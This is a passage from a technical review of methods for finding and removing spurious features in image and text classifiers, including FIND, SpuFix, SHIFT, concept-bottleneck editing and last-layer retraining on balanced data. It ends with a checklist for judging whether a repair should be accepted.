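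Adebayo and colleagues did not test sparse layers or class-wise components, but there is reason to expect these to do better with visible cues. They advise computing heatmaps on images that contain the suspected cue, which is impossible when nobody suspects it. Each learned feature comes with the training photographs that activate it most, so if a feature responds to a hospital tag, the tag should be in all of those photographs. A blurred background would still be easy to overlook, because photographs often have one.

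### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests with planted cues are more encouraging, but people often know in advance what to look for. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to the training recordings of a classifier that recognises emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. But the explanation for a model trained on the original recordings also gave a cough some importance. The researchers think this is accurate, since a cough may slightly disrupt the predictions of a model trained on few of them. A highlighted cough is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut.

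*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark spurious concepts in two interpretable classifiers, one of which included some possibly spurious concepts that the researchers had added. The instructions explained the problem, using the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by snow. The participants had therefore been warned, like one of Adebayo and colleagues' groups, and the results can't show whether people would become suspicious on their own.

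Other recent methods automate the search, so that a person only has to judge the results. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) looks at training examples in which a cue is present but the true label contradicts it. For a cue $b$ that usually accompanies label $k$, it measures

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat y = k \mid b \text{ present},\ y \ne k)$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\hat y$ the prediction. It compares this rate with the rate when the cue is absent, using a standard test for two proportions. The same test would work for images. Suppose the classifier calls 12 of 40 other animals at feeders hummingbirds, but only 8 of 400 other animals elsewhere. The rates are 30% and 2%, a difference of about eight standard errors. These numbers are illustrative, and ImageNet has few photographs of other animals at feeders, so the test might have too little data for the cues that are hardest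 to notice. *UNMASK* uses the comparison only to select cues for a further test with altered text.

*UNBOX* (2026) searches for the description that a classifier associates most strongly with a class, using only the classifier's output probabilities. For "daisy" it found background vegetation, and for "space bar" it found someone typing at a keyboard. The paper argues that a description far from the class's meaning may reflect a real bias in the classifier rather than a fault in the method. However, a poor search would also produce such descriptions. Testing the classifier on photographs of vegetation without daisies would help distinguish the two explanations.

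In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) train transcoders that span several layers of vision transformers and read the connections between units from the learned weights. Two units can have a large weight between them but almost never be active together, so they multiply each weight by how often both units are active on the same input. To find possible shortcuts, they compare the strength of the connections with how often the units occur together.

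Chen and colleagues tested whether the connections matter by replacing the ten most important units with their average values for 50 random ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% for CLIP, from 76% to 62% for DINO (an earlier relative of DINOv3) and from 70% to 44% for a transformer trained with labels. Replacing random units changed accuracy by at most six points. The test confirms that the units affect the decision, but people still have to judge whether any of them is spurious.

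One classifier can also use different shortcuts in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that many existing methods are less useful when the cues are unknown and vary in this way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* reports that sparse autoencoders show some promise for simple cues but often fail on data unlike their training data, and it still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge.

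An analyst can measure how well an inspection works by planting a cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The analyst adds, for instance, a small red square to some training photographs of one class and trains a copy of the classifier on them. A colleague who doesn't know about the square then inspects the copy's top features in the usual way. Repeating this with several cues, including faint and rare ones, would give an estimate of how many real cues the inspection misses.

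## Correcting the classifier by removing or reweighting features

An analyst who finds a harmful feature can try to repair the classifier by setting the feature to zero or changing its weight. Such repairs need testing because, as the bee example showed, setting a feature to zero can correct the classification of one photograph and make another wrong. A repair is worth keeping only if the classifier does better on new data, especially on examples where the feature is misleading.

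### Switching off features in text classifiers

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested such repairs with people in 2020. Their method, FIND, works as follows on a classifier with 30 learned features.

1. Make a word cloud for each feature from the phrases of two to four words that activate it in the training texts.
2. Show each cloud to ten online workers, who pick the class it fits or answer that it could be either.
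3. Disable the feature if the majority doesn't pick the class that the feature's weights support.
4. Freeze the extractor and refit the decision layer on the original training data.

To disable features, the method adds a mask $\mathbf{Q}$ to the decision layer:

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each weight in $\mathbf{W}$ by the matching entry of the mask $\mathbf{Q}$, whose entries all start at one. Setting a feature's column in $\mathbf{Q}$ to zero removes that feature from every class, and refitting can't bring it back because $\mathbf{Q}$ stays fixed.

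The first experiment tested whether people can judge features from word clouds. The researchers trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and ranked the features by the workers' scores. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. Disabling the ten best features lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.710, and disabling the worst ten raised it to 0.743. On product reviews, however, disabling the worst ten lowered it from 0.829 to 0.821, so even features that people rated poorly held some useful information.

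The second experiment concerned gender bias in a classifier that reads biographies and decides whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse. Because gender goes with occupation in the training data, such classifiers often get female surgeons and male nurses wrong. One measure of this bias compares false positive rates:

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t \in \{\text{male},\,\text{female}\}} \big|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\big|$$

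FPR is the false positive rate over all texts, and $\text{FPR}_t$ is the rate over texts that mention gender $t$. If the overall rate were 10%, the male rate 5% and the female rate 20%, the measure would be 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. A second measure, FNED, is computed the same way from false negative rates.

| Biographies | Features disabled | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
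| Workers' votes | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |

The figures are averages over three classifiers. Workers had kept features for phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which are about nursing but also reveal the person's gender. Under the stricter rule, one annotator disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word. This disabled hardly any more features than the workers' votes did, so the further drop in bias must come mostly from disabling different features, rather than more of them.

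The third experiment tested the classifiers on texts from a new source. The classifiers, trained to separate Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, relied partly on the names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. F1 on the newsgroups fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but on web pages about the same subjects it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. The drop on the newsgroups is not evidence against disabling the features, since a classifier that stops using a shortcut should do a little worse where the shortcut works.

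The gain was much smaller when the training data had no such obvious shortcut. In classifiers trained on clothing reviews, the votes disabled six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews. Their F1 on music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701.

### Where the votes made things worse

The same procedure failed on a classifier of abusive language whose training data linked women with abuse. The votes disabled 12 features, but FPED rose from 0.232 to 0.303 and FNED from 0.212 to 0.220.

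The problem was that many features mixed abuse with gender, for example by responding to "these girls are terrible". Workers rightly judged these features relevant to abuse, so they were kept. With 12 other features removed, the refitted layer probably relied on them more. The refit also used the same biased training data, so nothing in it favored lowering their weights.

The stricter rule disabled 18 features and reduced the two measures to 0.205 and 0.184, but F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743. On a second collection of abusive comments, it lowered F1 by about one point, and FPED stayed close to its original value. Splitting the mixed features first, as described earlier for the clock and cauliflower neuron, might avoid some of the loss in F1.

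Removal can also have too little effect. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried another kind of text network, a bidirectional LSTM, on the restaurant reviews. Disabling 20 of its 30 features lowered F1 from 0.799 to 0.763 at most, because the remaining features carried much of the same information. An unwanted cue could likewise survive in the features that remain. Disabling the middle ten features also hurt performance more than disabling the ten that people rated best, perhaps because the word clouds described this network's features badly.

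### Subtracting only the positive part

FIND removes a feature from every class. SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues propose for image classifiers, is narrower. It uses their class-wise neural PCA, which splits the logit of class $k$ exactly into a constant and the contributions $\alpha_{kl}(x)$ of the components. For each component that people have marked as spurious, SpuFix replaces $\alpha_{kl}$ with $\min(\alpha_{kl}, 0)$. A positive contribution becomes zero and a negative one stays as it is. The difference between the old and new values is $\max(\alpha_{kl}, 0)$, so the repaired logit is

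$$z_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = z_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_{kl}(x),\, 0\big)$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for the class. This needs no retraining and no new labels. Neuhaus and colleagues keep the negative contributions because they have a different meaning.

The bee photograph shows how this differs from setting the feature to zero. Suppose the feeder feature is a component by itself. It adds 2.40 to this photograph's hummingbird logit and an average of 0.36 across hummingbird photographs, so its contribution as a component is the difference, 2.04. SpuFix subtracts 2.04 rather than the full 2.40. The hummingbird logit falls from 2.80 to 0.76, below the bee logit of 2.15, so the classifier predicts "bee". For the blurred hummingbird at a feeder, SpuFix lowers the hummingbird logit from 3.55 to 1.51. The bee logit stays at 1.50, so the classifier still gets this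 photograph right, but only by 0.01.

SpuFix is also limited because it measures contributions relative to the class average. In the example, a feeder therefore still adds its average of 0.36 to the score. This has little effect for a cue in 15% of the photographs, but a cue that appears in most of them would keep most of its influence.

To repair a different network, SpuFix has to find the same cue among that network's features. For each spurious component, it looks for the direction $b$ of length one that best follows the component's values over the training images of the class:

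$$b_{kl} = \underset{\|b\|=1}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{i \in \text{class } k} b^\top\big(\tilde c_k(x_i) - \bar{\tilde c}_k\big)\,\alpha_{kl}(x_i)$$

Here $\tilde c_k(x)$ lists the new network's contributions and $\bar{\tilde c}_k$ is their class average. The sum equals $b^\top s$, where $s$ is the total of the centred contributions, each multiplied by $\alpha_{kl}(x_i)$. The best direction is therefore $s$ divided by its length, so no search is needed. Directions for two cues can overlap. To avoid subtracting the same evidence twice, the method first expresses each image's contributions in terms of all the directions together.

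The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the spurious score from the previous section, for which 1 is best.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |
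| EVA-Giant | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

SpuFix works best by far in the first network, where the researchers found the components. Stronger models have less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, because SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score in the first network and about 7% in EVA-Giant. The matched directions probably capture the cues less well than the original components do.

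The test also favours the first network because the researchers chose the test photographs for their high values on the components that SpuFix cuts. The small check on 30 unselected photographs, in which errors fell from 21 to 7, doesn't have this problem. Neuhaus and colleagues consider the loss of 0.6 points of accuracy a rather good sign. In classes such as "puck", the cropped test image often doesn't show the object, so the network could classify it correctly only by using the surroundings.

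### Removing autoencoder units by hand

Both of these methods act on the features that enter the decision layer. SHIFT, a method Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), acts on features earlier in the network. Their classifier uses Pythia-70M to sort biographies into professors and nurses. To make the task as hard as possible, they trained it only on male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicts the label perfectly, and no reweighting of these examples could indicate whether the classifier should use gender or profession.

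1. Train sparse autoencoders at many points in the language model.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss $m$ would change if each unit were zero. The simplest estimate for a unit with activation $a$ is $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$. The researchers used a more accurate version that takes the gradient at ten values between $a$ and zero.
3. Keep the units with large effects. There were 67.
4. Look at the texts that activate each unit and at the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
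5. Set the irrelevant units to zero. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, such as one that promotes words associated with women.
6. If desired, train the classifier further on the original data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession had the lowest accuracy. The last column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, which would be 50% for a classifier that ignored gender and got every profession right.

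| Version | Profession | Worst group | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 |
| Best 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 |
| Best 55 units removed | 88.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| SHIFT, then more training | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 |

"Best" means that a program found the neurons or units that contributed most to predicting gender, using balanced data with gender labels. People who only read the units did as well overall and 13 points better on the worst group. Further training on the biased data didn't restore the classifier's reliance on gender, presumably because the units that carried it stayed off.

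The result is strong, but the test covered only one small model and one cue, and the researchers who judged the units knew that the cue was gender. It shows that autoencoder units can make precise removal possible, but not that people would notice a cue they weren't expecting. The comparison with neurons is also slightly unequal, because the researchers set the units to zero but replaced the neurons' activations with their averages. They gave up on having people choose neurons because almost none were interpretable.

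### What automated tests of SHIFT measure

Reading units takes time, so researchers soon automated the procedure. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human with a language model that judged which units were interpretable. Scores with and without its judgments had a correlation of 0.81, and the paper recommends the faster version without a judge as a stand-in. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, includes this score:

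$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

The three accuracies are those of the biased classifier after removal, the biased classifier before removal, and a classifier trained directly on the intended label. A score of 1 means removal recovered all the lost accuracy. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

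Automated scores are much lower. In one set of results from *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the score rises from 0.094 with two units removed to 0.526 with 100, then falls to 0.342 with 500, probably because removing so many units also destroys information about the profession. The tests differ from SHIFT in ways that could explain the lower scores. They use a probe trained on the spurious label to choose units, without anyone reading them, and they usually edit one layer, while SHIFT edited many. They also don't retrain the classifier after the removal, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains.

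*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a more basic problem with the score. When Chanin removed 500 units, the score fell as the autoencoders trained, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With the usual ten units removed, the score also fell for two of four autoencoders. The 2024 study had found that scores improved with training on average, so the result depends on the autoencoder and the setting. Chanin also ran the test on artificial activations built from known features. When many units were removed, autoencoders that had recovered those features better tended to score worse.

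Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use this score to compare autoencoders. This doesn't refute SHIFT, since the benchmark leaves out the human judgment that SHIFT depends on. But a successful removal is weak evidence that the removed units are named correctly, because removing hundreds of units can weaken a cue even if few of them match a real feature.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SHIFT improves further with autoencoders trained for a particular subject area. But it used balanced data to pick the units, and SHIFT is supposed to work without such data.

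### Letting people delete named concepts

A person can make a similar repair without interpreting any units if the concepts already have names. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) convert an existing network into a classifier that bases its decisions on named concepts. They find a direction for each concept, using example images or CLIP's text encoder, and measure how far each image's features extend along it. They then use the elastic net to fit a sparse layer that classifies images from these values.

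To repair the classifier, a user sets the weight of an unwanted concept to zero for one class. This also lowers the class's logit whenever the concept is present, so the class can start losing to its rivals. A second version of the repair compensates by enlarging the weights that remain:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\|w_P\|_1}{\|w_{\tilde P}\|_1}\right)$$

Here $w_P$ are the deleted positive weights and $w_{\tilde P}$ are the remaining ones. Suppose "table" has weights of 0.6 for dog, 0.4 for legs and 0.2 for wood. Deleting "dog" doubles the other two, to 0.8 and 0.4, so the total stays at 1.2.

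The researchers tested this on ten tasks in which one class always appeared with a certain object in training, such as tables with dogs, but not in the test. Deleting the misleading concept, which they already knew, raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and rescaling the other weights as well raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on examples from the test setting reached 85.9%.

They then gave nine such tasks to 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and deleted any that seemed wrong, without being told which object was misleading. On average they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

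| Repair | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random concepts deleted | 60.4% |
| Concepts deleted by people | 71.9% |
| Best concepts deleted, using test data | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuned on test data | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved their classifiers on average over the nine tasks, but only eight did so in every task. Randomly deleting the same number of concepts from the same list of ten slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain came from people's choices. This comparison makes the result better evidence than most. The figures omit the other classes. A class's accuracy can rise because the classifier assigns it more images, including some that belong to other classes, so a full test would report accuracy for every class.

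The concepts often can't express everything the original network used, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid that adds a second linear layer on the original features. The hybrid is more accurate, but the unwanted cue can still affect its predictions through that layer. In the test where the researchers knew the cue, deleting and rescaling gained 5.8 points in the hybrid, compared with 9.3 in the simple version. In the study with volunteers, the two versions gained about the same.

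An automated agent, rather than a person, could choose which features to keep. MAIA, the agent mentioned earlier, also looks for failures, as the survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) notes. Its developers had it choose features for a dog-breed classifier, using images with misleading backgrounds. MAIA experimented on neurons in the last layer, kept those that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background, and left the rest out of a new decision layer. Using fewer neurons can itself change a classifier's behaviour, so the fair comparison for such an agent is with the same number of neurons chosen at random or by a lasso fit.

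### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

All these repairs depend on a person or program judging features correctly. Deep feature reweighting is a simpler method that skips that step. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, observes that ordinary training gives a network features for both the object and the background. If the object features are already there, changing their weights may be enough. The method trains the network as usual, freezes the feature extractor, and fits a new decision layer on a small dataset in which every group is the same size. A group is a combination of class and cue, such as bees at feeders.

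The following illustrative numbers show why balance changes the weights.

| Group | Training data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, feeder | 90 | 10 |
| Hummingbird, no feeder | 10 | 10 |
| Bee, feeder | 10 | 10 |
| Bee, no feeder | 90 | 10 |

In the training data, 90% of the photographs with a feeder show a hummingbird, so a large weight on the feeder improves predictions. In the balanced data the share is 50%, so the feeder doesn't help predict the class, and training should give it little weight in the new layer. The drawback is that the new layer is trained on 40 photographs instead of 200.

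Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why retraining the last layer works. Earlier research had found that it helped even on data as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining, on two image and two text tasks. Retraining substantially improved the worst group's accuracy only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. Ordinary training on equally balanced data did about as well, so the benefit comes from the balance and not from retraining in two stages.

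On one text task, the worst group's accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, but Hill and colleagues report that the fully balanced version performs best among methods of this kind.

That version needs to know which group each example belongs to. Automatic feature reweighting, another method that Hill and colleagues analyse, avoids this by giving each held-out example a weight proportional to

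$$\beta_{y}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the original network's probability for the correct class, $\gamma$ sets the strength, and $\beta_y$ corrects for the size of the class. With $\gamma$ at 4, an example that the network gave a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one it gave 0.9. Bees at feeders would thus get large weights without anyone labelling the feeders. So would photographs with wrong labels, which is a good reason to check the labels first.

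Retraining the last layer can't restore information that the extractor has thrown away. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer, so they select features from all layers before retraining. They report significant gains for the worst groups on several standard tests. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) combines accuracy per group with heatmaps of single neurons, a useful way to check whether a retrained layer still uses neurons that respond to the spurious cue.

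### Training with noise outside the object

Core risk minimisation changes the extractor as well. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla and colleagues use the heatmaps of core features as masks that mark the object in each training image. They then train a network to classify images correctly when everything outside the mask is noisy:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{n}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x + n \odot (1 - c)),\, y\big)$$

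Here $c$ is the mask, close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $n$ is random noise. If no mask is available, setting $c$ to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. The networks tended to overfit to the noise, so the researchers left it out of a random half of the batches. They also added a penalty that grows when small changes outside the mask would affect the loss:

$$\big\|(1-c) \odot \nabla_x\, \ell(h_\theta(x), y)\big\|^2$$

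The results are for a ResNet-50, averaged over four runs.

| Training | Ordinary images | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| With noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| With penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| With both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

Using both raised accuracy on images with noisy backgrounds by 12 points without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. Some of the gain probably came from training the networks on the same kind of noise. If they had only become tolerant of noise, they should also have done better with noise on the object, but they did slightly worse. That drop is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence that the gain came from more than noise tolerance.

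Core risk minimisation also requires human inspection. The masks came from workers' judgments of 5,000 pairs of classes and neurons, and any mistakes in those judgments carry over into the training. The method retrains the whole network, so it needs more computation than the other repairs described here.

### Removal or balanced data?

Two of the studies compared removing features by hand with training on suitable data, and the training worked better in both. In the SHIFT experiment, training on balanced data raised the worst group's accuracy by 67.5 points. Removing units by hand achieved 76% of that gain, or 96% with further training. In the study of named concepts, deleting concepts by hand achieved about half the gain from fine-tuning on the test setting.

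The more recent *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) treats a spurious feature as if it were a class of its own and edits the network to weaken its response to that feature by a chosen amount. It reports higher worst-group accuracy on two image datasets than the other methods it compared, including some that use group labels. Weakening the response too much lowered worst-group accuracy again, because a different group, which relied more on the removed feature, became the worst. Choosing the amount well therefore requires some examples from every group, as balanced retraining does.

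If the analyst has even a few hundred examples that contradict the cue, such as bees at feeders and hummingbirds away from them, balanced retraining is the repair to try first. It needs few resources, has the best record, and doesn't require a correct name for every feature. Without such examples, as in the SHIFT experiment, balancing is impossible and removing features by hand may be the only option.

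Inspection is still useful for balanced retraining because it can show which cue to balance, as it did with the feeder. It can also speed up the labelling. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that sorting the training images by a component's value puts those with the cue near the top. They rejected relabelling all of ImageNet as too much work, but a person could relabel a single class of about 1,300 images in an afternoon.

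### When to accept a repair

Most of these studies left out at least one check that could have changed their conclusions. The following procedure includes the main ones.

1. Write down the suspected cue, the planned change and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before looking at any test results.
2. Set aside test examples that played no part in finding the feature, choosing it or tuning the repair. Sort them into groups by class and cue.
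3. Measure accuracy in every group, before and after the repair.
4. Collect images that show the cue alone, without using the feature to select them. Report the spurious score and the percentage that the classifier assigns to the class.
5. Measure overall accuracy and accuracy for each class. If the repair removes a feature from all classes, look closely at those for which it is core.
6. Repeat the repair at least 20 times with random features in place of the chosen ones. Use equally many, with similar activity and weights. If the repair includes a refit, also run the refit without removing anything.
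7. If there are enough balanced examples, retrain the last layer on some of them and compare the results on the others.

The following illustrative results come from removing the feeder feature in a classifier of hummingbirds and bees.

| Test photographs | Number | Original | Feeder removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbirds at feeders | 200 | 95% | 90% | 94–95% |
| Hummingbirds elsewhere | 800 | 80% | 80% | 79–80% |
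| Bees at feeders | 20 | 40% | 80% | 35–45% |
| Bees elsewhere | 980 | 90% | 90% | 89–90% |
| All | 2,000 | 86.0% | 85.9% | 85.2–86.0% |

The repair slightly lowers overall accuracy, but it doubles accuracy for bees at feeders, which no random removal came close to doing. It also lowers accuracy for hummingbirds at feeders by five points. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the limit the analyst set beforehand and on which mistake matters more in use.

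The group of 20 bees is the weakest part of the test, because with so few photographs, chance alone typically moves an accuracy of 40% by about 11 points. With 200 photographs, that would fall to about 3.5 points, so the analyst should collect more before relying on the result. If the classifier still calls most empty feeders hummingbirds after the repair, other features probably carry the same cue, and the analyst should next look for the glass-tube neuron that the first search left out.
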